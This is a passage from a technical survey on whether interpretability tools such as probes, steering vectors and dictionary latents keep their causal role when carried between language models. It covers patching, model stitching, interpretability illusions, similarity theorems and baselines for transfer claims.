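Chen and colleagues used this test to check whether a latent keeps its function when a map carries it from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. Many attention heads put most of their attention on the beginning-of-sequence token when inactive, and a latent can switch a head off by directing its attention there. Chen and colleagues found such a latent in GPT-2 small, and removing its contribution to one head's input lowered that head's attention to that token. After the transfer, a head in GPT-2 medium responded in the same way. The transferred latent had the opposite effect on another head, switching it on, which they call somewhat mysterious.

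This is weaker evidence of a preserved role than it may seem. GPT-2 medium has 224 heads above the point where the latent attaches (14 layers of 16). With that many, a random direction of the same size might also lower one head's attention to the first token and raise another's. Running random directions through the same search would show how often this happens. The opposite effect, switching heads on, also needs a comparison with GPT-2 small. If the latent switches some heads on there too, the effect is part of its original role, and if not, the role has changed. One sign of change is that more of the latent's decoder direction now lies where it barely affects the readout matrix's output, with the share rising from 0.27 to 0.77.

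The other function Chen and colleagues checked is regulating the model's confidence. Just before the readout, the model rescales the residual stream vector according to its length. A feature that writes a long vector into directions with little direct effect on the logits therefore shrinks all the logits and spreads the probability more evenly, without favouring any particular token. Two latents in GPT-2 small have the signs of such an entropy feature, which are a large norm and a large component in the directions with the lowest 2% of the readout's singular values. The latents carried over to GPT-2 medium have both signs too.

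Both signs in that geometric result come from measurements that leave the latent in place, so they show that the transferred latent could regulate confidence. Ablating it in each model would test whether it does, since removing it should make the predictions sharper while hardly changing how the tokens are ranked. The work covers one attention latent and two entropy latents in a single pair of models, which gives good reason to expect that such functions can transfer but is too small a sample to estimate how often they do.

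### Comparing effect profiles

A single average effect is a poor summary for comparing models. It is better to run the same intervention on the same prompts in both and keep every result. Write e(p) for the effect on prompt p in the source and e′(p) for the effect in the target. Then

agreement = Σ e(p) e′(p) / √( Σ e(p)² · Σ e′(p)² )

relative strength = Σ e(p) e′(p) / Σ e(p)²

with the sums over prompts. The table gives invented effects of an ablation on the log-probability of the right answer.

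| Prompt | Source | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −2.0 |
| Average | −0.90 | −0.48 | −0.90 |
| Agreement with source | | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Relative strength | | 0.51 | 0.06 |

In target A, the feature affects the same prompts as in the source model, at about half the strength. Its average effect in target B matches the source's, but it affects entirely different prompts there. Comparing only the averages would therefore make B look like the better match.

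If the two models share a vocabulary, replacing each product with a dot product of logit changes turns the agreement into the causal similarity used earlier for two latents. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't alter a model's predictions, so one first subtracts the average change from each vector of logit changes. If the models don't share a vocabulary, the comparison has to use a score that exists in both, such as the preference for the true answer over the false one. The prompts should be ones that both models answer correctly, since removing a feature can't take away a correct answer that the model didn't give.

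Agreement also has a baseline above zero, because removing almost anything makes a model less sure of the right answer, so two unrelated latents will often have effects of the same sign. Averaging the agreement between deliberately mismatched pairs, such as the source latent and a random latent from the target's dictionary, gives this baseline. Chen and colleagues' attribution correlation is a related measure that takes less compute.

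### Swapping states between two models

Another way to compare two models is to insert a value from one into the other, rather than run the same test on each. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) did this with entire activations. A small neural network learned to convert one model's middle-layer state on a question into another model's state on the same question. The converted state then replaced the target model's own state at the end of the bare prompt "Answer:", and the target wrote 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if, out of 20 questions, the text was closest to the one the source model had read.

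The learned conversion looked equally good in all three pairs of models. Given a source state, it picked out the target's own state for the same question 45–50% of the time, against 5% by chance. Insertions from Qwen2-0.5B into Phi-3-mini succeeded in 23.3% of trials, against 0% when the inserted state came from a wrong question, but insertions into Mistral-7B never succeeded from either source model.

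The one positive result is fragile. It is 7 successes in 30 trials, which consist of ten questions with three random seeds each. The reported p-value of 0.047, corrected for three comparisons, treats the trials as independent. However, the successes could have come from as few as three questions, and a test that treated questions as the units would then be far from significant. The failures in Mistral have two possible explanations. The conversion may have lost what Mistral needs, or a state inserted at that layer and token may have no influence on Mistral's output. Inserting Mistral's own state for the question would distinguish between them, because it involves no conversion.

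Elsewhere, the study used untrained models as a control when comparing the representations of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5 for similarity. Centred kernel alignment, a widely used index, was 0.81–0.82 for randomly initialised copies of the two models but about 0.01 for the trained ones. A measure based on which texts are each other's nearest neighbours gave the expected order, with 0.18–0.30 for the trained models and 0.05–0.06 for the untrained ones. Without the untrained copies, there would have been no way to tell which index to trust. The insertions used the wrong question as the control instead of untrained models.

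#### Learning the alignment from the swaps

Cárdenas Piepereit fitted the conversion first and tested its effects afterwards. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, makes the effects themselves the training signal. Each model i gets a matrix Qᵢ, a rotation with a scale factor, which re-expresses its activation h in new coordinates. A mask D selects the first few of these. To move information from model S into model T, one rotates both activations, overwrites T's selected coordinates with those of S, and rotates back:

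h′ = Q_T⁻¹ [ (I − D) Q_T h_T + D Q_S h_S ]

Model T continues from h′ and should produce the output that the inserted information implies. Training adjusts the matrices, with both models frozen, until this works in every direction: from S to T, from T to S, and between two inputs of the same model. The reported score is the accuracy on new cases in the worst direction.

Most of the tests use small networks that learned to count by reading some tokens and then producing the same number of tokens. In recurrent networks, which update a single running state, swapping as few as four coordinates transferred the count between two networks trained from different random starts. Two standard similarity indices suggested that the hidden states of a recurrent network and a small transformer were quite similar, but swaps between them mostly failed. The transformer recomputes the count from the earlier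 tokens at each step, so overwriting its current state doesn't change the number it will produce. Networks that had learned to round the count or reduce it modulo 4 also held numbers in a form that a plain counting network couldn't fully use.

The only language model test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Grant fine-tuned to be toxic or non-toxic. Swaps worked better between two toxic versions than between a toxic and a non-toxic one, so comparing a suspect model with known ones this way might one day help to identify it.

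For a transferred tool, this kind of search answers a slightly different question. It finds out whether any alignment of the chosen kind lets the two models exchange information, while an auditor wants to know whether the particular alignment behind the tool does. A fixed map and a carried tool are enough to test that. Suppose the source's probe w reads the value w·x on some text. Into the target's activation y one writes along the carried steering vector Fv until the carried probe reads the same value:

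y′ = y + [ w·x − w·(Ry + r) ] Fv / (w·RFv)

This formula does not use the outcome of the test. If the target then behaves as the source's text implies, the probe, the steering vector and the map are all consistent with how the target uses the concept.

### Why a matched latent leaves the effect open

Activation agreement and probe accuracy both come from watching a model run on ordinary text. Guo and colleagues prove that evidence of this kind can't, in general, determine what an intervention will do. Suppose a researcher has recorded activations x₁, …, xₙ and the model's score F at each of them. Take a vector u perpendicular to all the differences between these activations and define

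F′(x) = F(x) + u·(x − x₁)

F and F′ have the same value at every recorded activation, so every correlation, probe and ranking is the same for both. But adding a steering vector v changes the two scores by amounts that differ by u·v. Since u can have any length and point either way, the records are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign, unless v lies within the span of the recorded differences. In the experiments, a group of comparable prompts has at most eleven members, so their differences span at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering vector lies outside that span.

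More prompts widen the span, but they still can't expose an idle copy that always varies together with the direction the model reads.

With the model's weights, one backward pass per prompt gives the gradient of the score, which the records lack. The gradient provides a first-order estimate of the effect of removing or adding any latent in the dictionary. Guo and colleagues tested these estimates on four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, mostly on short factual and lexical questions. When they removed single latents, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of the cases where removal had an effect, while a probe's coefficient did so in 17–35%. Part of that gap arises because the evaluation counts a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe read only the last token, so it predicted zero for every latent that fires only earlier in the prompt.

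Among candidates selected by a statistical discovery method, the gradient ranked the latent with the strongest actual steering effect first in 16 of 28 comparisons, while the method's own statistic did so in 3 and the probe coefficient in 1. But when a latent was pushed to five times its largest observed activation, the gradient's estimate of the effect was off by more than half for most latents. The gradient can therefore screen candidates, but it can't replace an intervention at the intended strength.

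A second difficulty is that a latent may not have the same effect in every context. Hoang and colleagues removed each latent from Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts and checked whether the resulting logit changes pointed in the same direction. They tested latents tied to operations on the prompt, such as copying a word, and latents tied to stored facts about cities and countries.

Of 239 selections of the first kind, across three dictionary designs and four tasks, 159 showed no pattern that the method could classify and 74 had diffuse effects. Only three pushed the output in one consistent direction, as did 25 of the roughly 10,600 fact-related latents with enough data. Fact-related latents more often had effects confined to a few directions, in 14–36% of cases depending on the dictionary. These results come from one layer of one model, and the classes depend on thresholds that the researchers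 set.

The effects of a copying latent vary across prompts, since copying "apple" and copying "car" raise different logits. A latent's decoder direction or average effect on the output is therefore a poor guide to what removing it does on a given prompt, so comparing two models requires comparing effects prompt by prompt. A copying latent whose effects vary widely across prompts in both models could still have an agreement near 1, because in both it raises the logit for "apple" when the prompt calls for "apple".

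Opiełka and colleagues found a similar split among attention heads. They studied seven relations, such as opposites and plurals, in four models. They ranked each model's heads by causal effect and, separately, by how consistently a head's output encodes the relation when the prompt is in English, in French or in multiple-choice form. The top five heads on the two lists never overlapped, and the top 20 shared at most four. The heads that encode the relation consistently could still steer the models, more weakly but more evenly across formats. Matching components between models by what they represent will therefore probably select different components than matching them by causal effect.

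When a carried latent fires on the same tokens as the original, the gradient in the target model is the least compute-intensive first check of its role.

### How interventions mislead

#### Activations that never occur

Suppose a direction's value on ordinary text always lies between 8 and 12. Setting it to zero moves the activation by about 10, more than twice the width of that range, so the later layers may fail for reasons unrelated to the feature. In a severe case, Cárdenas Piepereit found that replacing the state at a model's first token, where activations are unusually large, ruined everything the model wrote afterwards, and had to move the insertion to the last token of a longer prompt.

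The usual remedy is to insert only values that the model produces. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define an interchange intervention as one that sets a variable to the value it would have had on a different input. Patching from a donor text does this. Each value is then realistic, but the combination is not always, because no text produces a Paris prompt with Tokyo's country. A donor with the same value is a useful control. For example, patching the country from a prompt about Lyon into one about Paris should change nothing, since both cities are in France, so any change measures the damage done by the patch.

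#### Backup components

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When they ablated the heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads that had contributed little before copied it instead. Ablating a feature can therefore have little effect on the output even when the model relies on that feature. Removing a probe's direction can have the same result, so compensation by later layers could partly explain why only 1.5% of answers changed in Usama and Chang's test.

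A backup component that compensates for a removed feature can make two models appear to use the feature differently even when its direct effect is the same in both. Suppose a feature adds 3 to a logit in both the source and target models, but only the target has a backup that restores 2.8 when the feature is removed. Removing the feature then lowers the logit by 3 in the source and by 0.2 in the target. Holding the outputs of later components at their values from the normal run while removing the feature isolates its direct effect, which is 3 in both models. The direct effect is better evidence that the two models use the feature alike, but an auditor who wants to delete a behaviour needs the total effect, which is only 0.2 in the target, so the deletion would hardly work there.

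#### Dormant pathways

Patching along a direction can also produce an effect through a route that the model never uses. Take an activation with two coordinates. The first is +1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but the later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on all text, yet the output depends on it. Now patch along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2, from a text with the concept into one without it:

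x = (−1, 0), x* = (1, 0)

x′ = x + (v·x* − v·x) v = (0, 1)

The second coordinate has gone from 0 to 1, and the output changes as though the model had read the concept, even though the model doesn't read it anywhere on this layer. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described this illusion in 2023. Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied that Makelov's definition would also classify explanations that most people find reasonable as illusions, and that the examples found in practice were due in large part to how the directions had been trained and evaluated.

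However common the illusion is, it is simple to check for. One splits the direction into the part that later layers ignore and the part they use, then patches along the second part alone. In the example, the second part is (0, 1). Both texts have the value 0 along it, so the patch has no effect and the illusion disappears. Carried directions probably need this check more than native ones, because errors in the map can easily put part of a carried direction where activations barely vary. Grant's method guards against the problem by including swaps within each model and keeping the exchanged subspace small, though Grant admits that neither guarantees a clean separation.

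#### Alignments that can fit anything

A successful alignment is weaker evidence when the alignment has more freedom. Geiger and colleagues discuss a circuit that checks whether two bits match, whether two other bits match, and whether the two results agree. If a system stores only the first result and the final answer, the second result can still be computed by comparing them. A map that may combine stored values will therefore find all three steps of the circuit in a system that stores only two. Geiger and colleagues warn that lax rules for such maps can admit too many claims about what a system represents.

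In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues used sufficiently flexible nonlinear maps to achieve perfect scores on swap tests, even in randomly initialised language models that couldn't do the task. Linear maps can also be too permissive when training rewards the right output. For example, a conventional stitch with only two dimensions scored almost perfectly in Grant's counting networks.

One remedy is to fit the same kind of alignment to an untrained copy of the target, with the same data and training time. If the swaps succeed there too, their success comes from the alignment rather than from anything the target learned. This control is stricter than Cárdenas Piepereit's, which left the conversion network untrained and so showed only that training that network made a difference.

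A linear map fitted only to match activations, like those of Chen and colleagues, avoids much of the problem because it isn't fitted to produce any particular intervention outcome. This holds only if the researcher also fixes the layer, token position and intervention strength before running the test, or chooses them on prompts excluded from the final test.

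## Why good geometric scores can hide a changed causal role

Consider two models that answer yes-or-no questions, and a layer in each with just two coordinates. In both models, both coordinates are +1 on every text where the answer is yes and −1 on every text where it is no. The models differ only in how the next step computes the log-odds of answering yes:

model A: output = 4x₁

model B: output = 4x₂

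A tool carried from A to B gets perfect scores. The identity map turns A's activations into B's without error. A dictionary that reconstructs A's activations exactly also reconstructs B's exactly, so splicing it in adds no loss. A probe that reads x₁ is always right in both models. Both models also assign the right answer a probability of 98.2% on every text.

Setting x₁ to zero reduces A's output to 0, so A answers at chance. Adding 2 to x₁ raises A's output by 8. Neither change affects B's output.

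FVU, activation agreement and probe accuracy depend only on the activations, but a coordinate's effect depends on whether the later layers use it. Added loss involves the later layers, but a perfect reconstruction leaves their input unchanged, so added loss is zero whichever coordinate they use. In the first-order formula for removing a latent, −zJd, the Jacobian J is (4, 0) in A and (0, 4) in B.

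Some tools would still work in the new model. The difference of means is (2, 2) in both models, adding it raises both outputs by 8, and removing the component along it reduces both models to chance performance. Problems arise with tools that single out one coordinate. For example, a steering vector optimised to raise A's output would point along (1, 0).

### Several maps fit equally well

The identity fits these activations perfectly, but so does any other matrix that sends (1, 1) to (1, 1). The table shows what three such maps do to the steering vector (2, 0), which raises A's output by 8.

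| Map from A to B | Error on the activations | Carried vector | Change in B's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Average of the two coordinates | 0 | (1, 1) | +4 |
| Swap of the two coordinates | 0 | (0, 2) | +8 |

These maps fit the activations equally well, so the choice between them depends on the fitting method. Ridge regression, which Sadeghi and Becker use, favours small weights and would produce something close to the averaging map. The carried vector would then seem to keep half its effect, although a swap would have kept all of it. More text would help only if the two coordinates differed on it.

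The difference between the models matters even if the states where they differ, such as (0, 1), never occur in the texts examined. An auditor who ablates or steers a model creates such states on purpose. Two coordinates that always agree on one collection of texts may also disagree on another. Suppose x₁ records whether a question contains a certain phrase and x₂ records what the question means. If a text produces (1, −1), A answers yes and B answers no.

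### Stitching as a functional test

An obvious way to bring the later layers into the comparison is model stitching, which joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, as in the GPT-2 hybrids that Chen and colleagues built. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015 for image classifiers, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, made the case for it as a general way to compare networks. They keep both networks frozen, train only the map s between them, and compute

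stitching penalty = min over s of loss(stitched model) − loss(receiving model)

A penalty near zero means that the first model's activations can replace the second model's own, at the cost of one simple map.

"Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations" objects to purely geometric indices mainly because they count everything in the activation, whether or not the network uses it. Adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation lowers its centred kernel alignment (CKA) score, although nothing of interest has changed. A stitch can ignore the noise. Stitching is also directional, so it can show that one representation is better than another, and it gives results in units such as percentage points of accuracy.

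In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, networks that differed only in their random initialisation could be stitched together with at most 3% more error. Networks trained with and without labels could be stitched together with at most 5% more error, even though CKA between them ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. As a control, they stitched the early layers of an untrained network to a trained one. The increase in error was large, especially at later layers, so the stitching map alone didn't explain the small increases in the other experiments.

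In the two-coordinate example, the stitching penalty is zero in both directions. Stitching runs B's later layers only on activations that A produces on ordinary text, where x₁ and x₂ agree. A low penalty therefore doesn't show that a tool which singles out x₁ will work in B.

A map that is free to discard coordinates may also fail to transfer tools. If training on a task makes the map drop coordinates the task doesn't need, the steering rule sends any vector in those coordinates to zero. The stitched model may then perform the task perfectly, even though the map can't transfer a latent that lies in those coordinates and matters on other text.

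### High scores between layers that do different work

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, stitched all 256 ordered pairs of 16 small image classifiers at every combination of layers. A layer stitched well into every layer at the same relative depth or earlier, though they had expected it to stitch well only to its counterpart and perhaps its neighbours. For example, activations near the end of one network could replace those near the start of another with little loss of accuracy.

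They offer two explanations. A late layer may still contain everything the receiving network needs to name the class, so the map only has to pass it on. Or the map may produce an unrealistic activation that happens to trigger the right answer. To test the second explanation, they compared the task-trained maps with maps trained to imitate the receiving network's real activations. The task-trained maps were usually further from the real activations, but not by enough to support a conclusion.

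Accuracy does not show that two layers perform the same step. If activations from a late layer of one network go into an early layer of another, the second network repeats processing that the first has already done and still produces the right answer.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found better evidence of unrealistic activations. They trained ten ResNet-18s, which are convolutional networks, and ten small vision transformers on a standard set of small images. They compared maps trained on the classification task with maps fitted directly to the receiver's activations. Their tests included whether each layer was measured as most similar to itself within one network, and to the layer at the same position in a second network.

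| Method | Same layer, ResNet | Same layer, transformer | Matching layer in another ResNet | Matching layer in another transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained on the task | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Stitch fitted to activations, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Stitch fitted to activations, scored by fitting error | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |

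The failures within a single network are striking because training started from a map fitted to the activations. For a layer matched with itself, that map is the identity, so training on the task moved it away from a perfect solution. Balogh and Jelasity also trained a detector for each layer to recognise activations unlike the layer's usual ones. In most cases, the detector could completely separate the task-trained stitch's output from real activations, even though the stitched networks were still accurate.

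Balogh and Jelasity recommend fitting the map to the activations, and nearly all the maps discussed so far for carrying probes, steering vectors and dictionaries are fitted this way. This protects those maps against the failure in the table's first row. It doesn't help with the two-coordinate example, where the map's output is exactly the receiver's real activation. They also validated their recommendation against differences in linear probe accuracy, which measure what can be read from a layer, not how the network uses it.

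As they point out, a stitch trained on the task is still useful as a negative test. If even a map with that much freedom can't make the receiving network work, the activations lack something the network needs or store it in a form that the map can't convert.

### Models that rely on different cues

In the examples so far, both networks responded to the same features of the input. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) report in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that stitching also works between classifiers with very different biases. It even works between models for entirely different tasks on different kinds of data, and when clustered random noise replaces the first model's activations. Smith and Marcu (2024) had already argued in *Comparing Apples and Oranges* that two models can make the same predictions while representing very different information.

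The result for noise has a simple explanation, at least if each cluster stands for one class. With ten classes and ten clusters in a space of at least nine dimensions, an affine map can send the cluster centres to any ten targets, as long as the centres are in general position. Those targets can be the activations that make the receiving network output "cat", "ship" and so on. The stitched network is then accurate, although the noise contains no information about the images except their labels. The untrained-network control wouldn't reveal the problem, because an untrained network's activations aren't grouped by class.

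A similar danger for a transferred tool is that the source model's probe and the target model's activations agree on the test texts for different reasons. For example, a deception probe might respond to formal tone in the source model, and the map might match that tone to a different feature that accompanies deception in the fitting texts. Every score will be good as long as the tone and that feature occur together.

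### Fitting the map on inputs the first model cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, answer this objection by changing the images they use to fit the map. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it over 200 steps until it produces almost the same activation as the original at the first model's stitching layer, though it looks nothing like the original to a person. They fit the map on these synthetic images, with the second model's responses to them as the target, and then test the stitched model on ordinary images.

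A small calculation shows why this exposes a difference in cues. Suppose the first model's activation is c = ±1, the colour of an object, and the second's is s = ±1, its shape, and that colour and shape always agree in ordinary images. The best linear map from c to s has the slope

mean(cs) / mean(c²) = 1

and the stitched model works perfectly. In the synthetic images, the search fixes the colour but places no constraint on the shape, so s varies independently of c. The mean of cs is then zero, and so is the slope. On ordinary images, the stitched model now gets an activation of 0 whatever the object is and answers at chance.

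Their main experiment stitched every first model into the same second model, a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary photographs in ten classes. One first model had been trained on photographs in which coloured pixels revealed the class, and it scored barely above chance on ordinary photographs. With standard stitching, even this model agreed closely with the second model at the deep layers, and the same was true with maps fitted directly to the activations. With the synthetic images, its agreement quickly fell to chance, about 10%. Agreement fell less for a second copy trained from a different random start. These results are averaged over three runs and were measured at nine places in the network.

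The synthetic images still carried class information for the first model, so they were not simply meaningless inputs on which no fitted map could work. Athanasiadis and colleagues checked this by also training maps on the images' labels, without using the second model's responses, and those maps continued to work well.

In another experiment, they added coloured pixels that neither model had seen in training. Standard stitches used the pixels. To measure how much, they moved the colours to the wrong classes and recorded how far agreement fell. When they fitted the stitch on synthetic images to match the second model's responses, the drop was much smaller and often close to zero.

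This is a real improvement, but without a known true value for similarity, they can judge the method only by whether its results look sensible. They tested it only on image classifiers. Applying it to text would take some adaptation, because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted in small steps the way pixels can.

It also misses the difference between A and B in the two-coordinate example if the two models share their early layers. Any input that A represents as (1, 1), synthetic or not, is also (1, 1) in B, so the fitted map and the agreement are still perfect. The method detects differences in the computation before a layer, but A and B differ in the computation after it. Detecting that difference requires removing or changing the coordinate itself, or finding inputs on which x₁ and x₂ differ.

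### A proof that similar representations are functionally similar

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove a result that at first seems to contradict all this. Two representations Z₁ and Z₂ of an input X are representationally similar, in their definition, if each contains everything the other does about X. They are functionally similar for a task Y if each contains everything the other does about Y. In terms of conditional mutual information, the functional condition is

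I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

and the representational condition is the same with X in place of Y. If the right answer to the task is a fixed function of the input, it can't depend on anything that isn't in the input. Representational similarity therefore implies functional similarity for every such task.

A second version limits the maps and predictors to a chosen family, such as affine functions. It holds if maps in the family can convert each representation into the other without loss, and if the family is closed under composition, meaning that applying one member after another gives a function that is also in the family. Affine functions are closed under composition, but neural networks of a fixed depth generally aren't, because composing two makes a deeper network. The scores computed from this theory also rely on the assumption that each model turns an input into an activation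 without randomness.

The two-coordinate example satisfies all these premises, since the activations are identical and the identity map is affine and lossless. The theorem's conclusion also holds there, because any prediction made from A's activations can be made equally well from B's. But "functional" in this theorem refers to what the best possible predictor could extract, and Almudévar and Ortega state that the models' own output layers need not make the same predictions. Intervening on x₁ tests how each model's output layer responds, which the theorem does not cover.

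The theorem is directly useful for probes because a probe is a predictor that the researcher supplies. If the map were lossless, the carried probe would work as well as it does in the source model. Real maps, such as those that Sadeghi and Becker fitted, are far from lossless.

Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. Nearly all pairs with representational similarity close to 1 also stitched well, keeping more than 95% of the native accuracy. Many pairs with low representational similarity stitched well too, because the task needs only part of the information in an activation. Stitching was often much better in one direction than the other, so they recommend testing both directions and reporting the lower score.

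They also tested the same networks on 100 fine categories and on 20 broader ones that group them. Similarity was almost always at least as high on the broad categories as on the fine ones, as their theory predicts. An auditor who checks a transferred map by measuring how often the target model refuses is using a very coarse task, with only two outcomes. A good result doesn't show that the map preserves finer distinctions, such as the one between two kinds of harmful request.

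In the experiments on fully connected networks, CKA, a popular similarity index, closely tracked the score from a fitted rotation with scaling (R² = 0.937). A high CKA is therefore mostly evidence that one set of activations is close to a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. Like the score from any such fit, CKA can be high even when the activations' causal role has changed.

### From similar behaviour to similar representations

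Other theorems run from outputs to activations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models whose predictions have the form

p(y | x) ∝ exp( f(x) · g(y) )

In a language model, f(x) is the vector just before the readout and g(y) is the readout's vector for token y. They build on a known result. If two models give exactly the same probabilities on every input and satisfy a diversity condition, there is an invertible matrix M with

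f(x) = M f′(x)  and  g(y) − g(y₀) = M⁻ᵀ [g′(y) − g′(y₀)]

where y₀ is any fixed token. The matrix carries the activations forward, and its inverse transpose carries the vectors that read them, just as in the rules for steering vectors and probes. This is close to what someone moving a tool would want, because it ties the readouts of the two models together as well as their activations.

The diversity condition requires the differences between activations to span all the dimensions, and likewise the differences between readout vectors. The two-coordinate example violates both requirements. The activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so their only difference lies along the diagonal. The two possible answers give only one difference between readout vectors, but spanning two dimensions takes at least two. The swap is a suitable matrix, but the activations fit the identity equally well. If some texts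 produced activations off the diagonal, A and B would give different answers on them, and the premise of identical outputs would fail instead.

The condition on the readout is easy to meet when the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions, as in GPT-2, which has roughly 50,000 tokens. The condition on the activations can also hold but be of little practical help. Suppose x₂ equals x₁ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The activations now span both dimensions, but the outputs of A and B typically differ by only 0.04, which corresponds to an average KL divergence of about 0.00001 nats. No ordinary behavioural test would distinguish the models, yet setting x₁ to zero still ruins A and leaves B intact.

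This is a mild case of a general problem. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their activations. They construct such pairs by rearranging the clusters of activations for different labels, moving the readout vectors with them, and then lengthening the readout vectors so that both models become more confident. As the length grows from 3 to 18, the KL divergence drops from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between the two models' best-matched directions stays near 0.001.

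They saw similar rearrangements in practice, in two classifiers trained on the same images with a two-dimensional final layer. The cluster for trucks lay between cars and ships in one and between cars and horses in the other. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between the models was about 1.1, so their predictions differed. This pair therefore shows that models can perform equally well with different geometry, but not that they can make the same predictions with different geometry.

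KL divergence misses such differences because it gives almost no weight to labels to which both models assign very low probability. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define another distance, based on how the log-probabilities of all but one of the labels vary across inputs. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the final-layer representations, on a scale where 1 means no similarity, is at most 2mε, where m is the number of dimensions. For a model with 2,304 dimensions, such as Gemma-2-2B, the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/4,608, or about 0.0002. Their own classifiers, with two dimensions, weren't close enough to each other for the bound to be informative.

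The results apply only to the last layer, and Nielsen and colleagues describe extending them to earlier layers as an open problem. Most dictionaries and steering vectors attach to middle layers, several layers before the output.

### Bounds on whether two models use the same algorithm

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) addresses causal role most directly. It tests whether two models perform a task with the same algorithm, without requiring anyone to describe that algorithm. The method creates variants of each model by altering components that earlier analysis found irrelevant to the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then measures how often a model's activations are closer, up to a linear map, to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. If this happens about half the time, the models count as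 equivalent and the score is near 1.

The test distinguished sorting from counting in networks whose algorithms were known. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs by hand that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting, and made 100 networks for each. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, GPT-2 models scored 0.73 with each other and Pythia models scored 0.92, but the score between the two families was 0.13. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. Two pairs of models from different families scored unexpectedly high, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain.

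Their theory bounds the distance between two algorithms, defined as the distance between the sets of networks that implement them:

distance ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

Here d is the linear distance between the two models' representations, and Δ limits how much the models' outputs differ. The two δ terms measure how far each model's layers are from a simple linear relationship with its output. The κ terms measure how much two networks can differ while still implementing the same algorithm, and ω measures how well one can recover the circuit's inner workings from the representations. Even if the representations and outputs match perfectly, the κ and ω terms remain.

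In the two-coordinate example, ω is the term that matters. Suppose the circuit records how much each coordinate contributes to the output. When the answer is yes, the contributions are (4, 0) in A and (0, 4) in B, a distance of about 5.7. Any function of the activations gives the same result for both models, so its error is at least 2.8 for one of them. The 2ω term is then at least about 5.7, and the bound can't rule out the difference between A and B. If the circuit recorded only the activations, ω could be zero, but the distance wouldn't reflect which coordinate each model reads.

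Conversely, a companion bound implies that if two algorithms are close, their representations can't be far apart unless the outputs differ or the layers lack the linear relationship. A large representational distance can therefore be evidence against a shared algorithm, but a small distance is much weaker evidence for one.

Sun and Toneva's test would probably treat A and B as equivalent. Variants of A replace x₂, which A doesn't use, with noise, and variants of B replace x₁. Every variant then has the answer in one coordinate and noise in the other. A linear map can swap the two, so A's variants are no closer to one another than to B's. Treating A and B as equivalent is reasonable if x₁ and x₂ are copies of the same quantity, since the models then differ only in which copy they use. But the steering vector (2, 0), carried from A through the identity map, would still have no effect in B.

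## Baselines and controls for a transfer claim

A raw score from any of these tests means little without two reference points. The floor is the score of a tool that has nothing to transfer, and the ceiling is the score of the best tool one could reasonably build for the target. The retention ratio subtracts the floor from both the raw score and the ceiling before dividing, so its usefulness depends on choosing both reference points well.

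The usual floor, a tool that guesses or does nothing, is often too low. Suppose the best single latent of a transferred dictionary classifies texts with an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.721 for a native dictionary. If the floor is guessing (0.5), the transferred dictionary retains 0.200/0.221, or 90%, of the native dictionary's gain over the floor. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that a dictionary with random decoder directions scores 0.692 on such a test. With that as the floor, retention falls to 0.008/0.029, or 28%. The native score has a standard deviation of 0.026 over three training runs, nearly as large as the 0.029 gap, so even the 28% is mostly noise.

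### Building a floor

Most floors take little compute. Each one guards against a particular mistake.

| Floor | How to build it | False conclusion it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | Always guess the more common label | The probe detects the concept, when it only matches the base rate |
| Text-only classifier | Train on the words, length and subject of each text, without activations | The activations add information, when the wording gives the answer away |
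| Shuffled labels | Permute the concept labels and repeat the whole procedure | The concept labels produced the score, when selection or the map did |
| Random dictionary parts | Freeze the encoder or decoder at random values and train the rest | A good score means the dictionary has found the model's own features |
| Untrained network | Randomise the target's weights, refit the map and score the tool again | The tool detects something the target learned in training |
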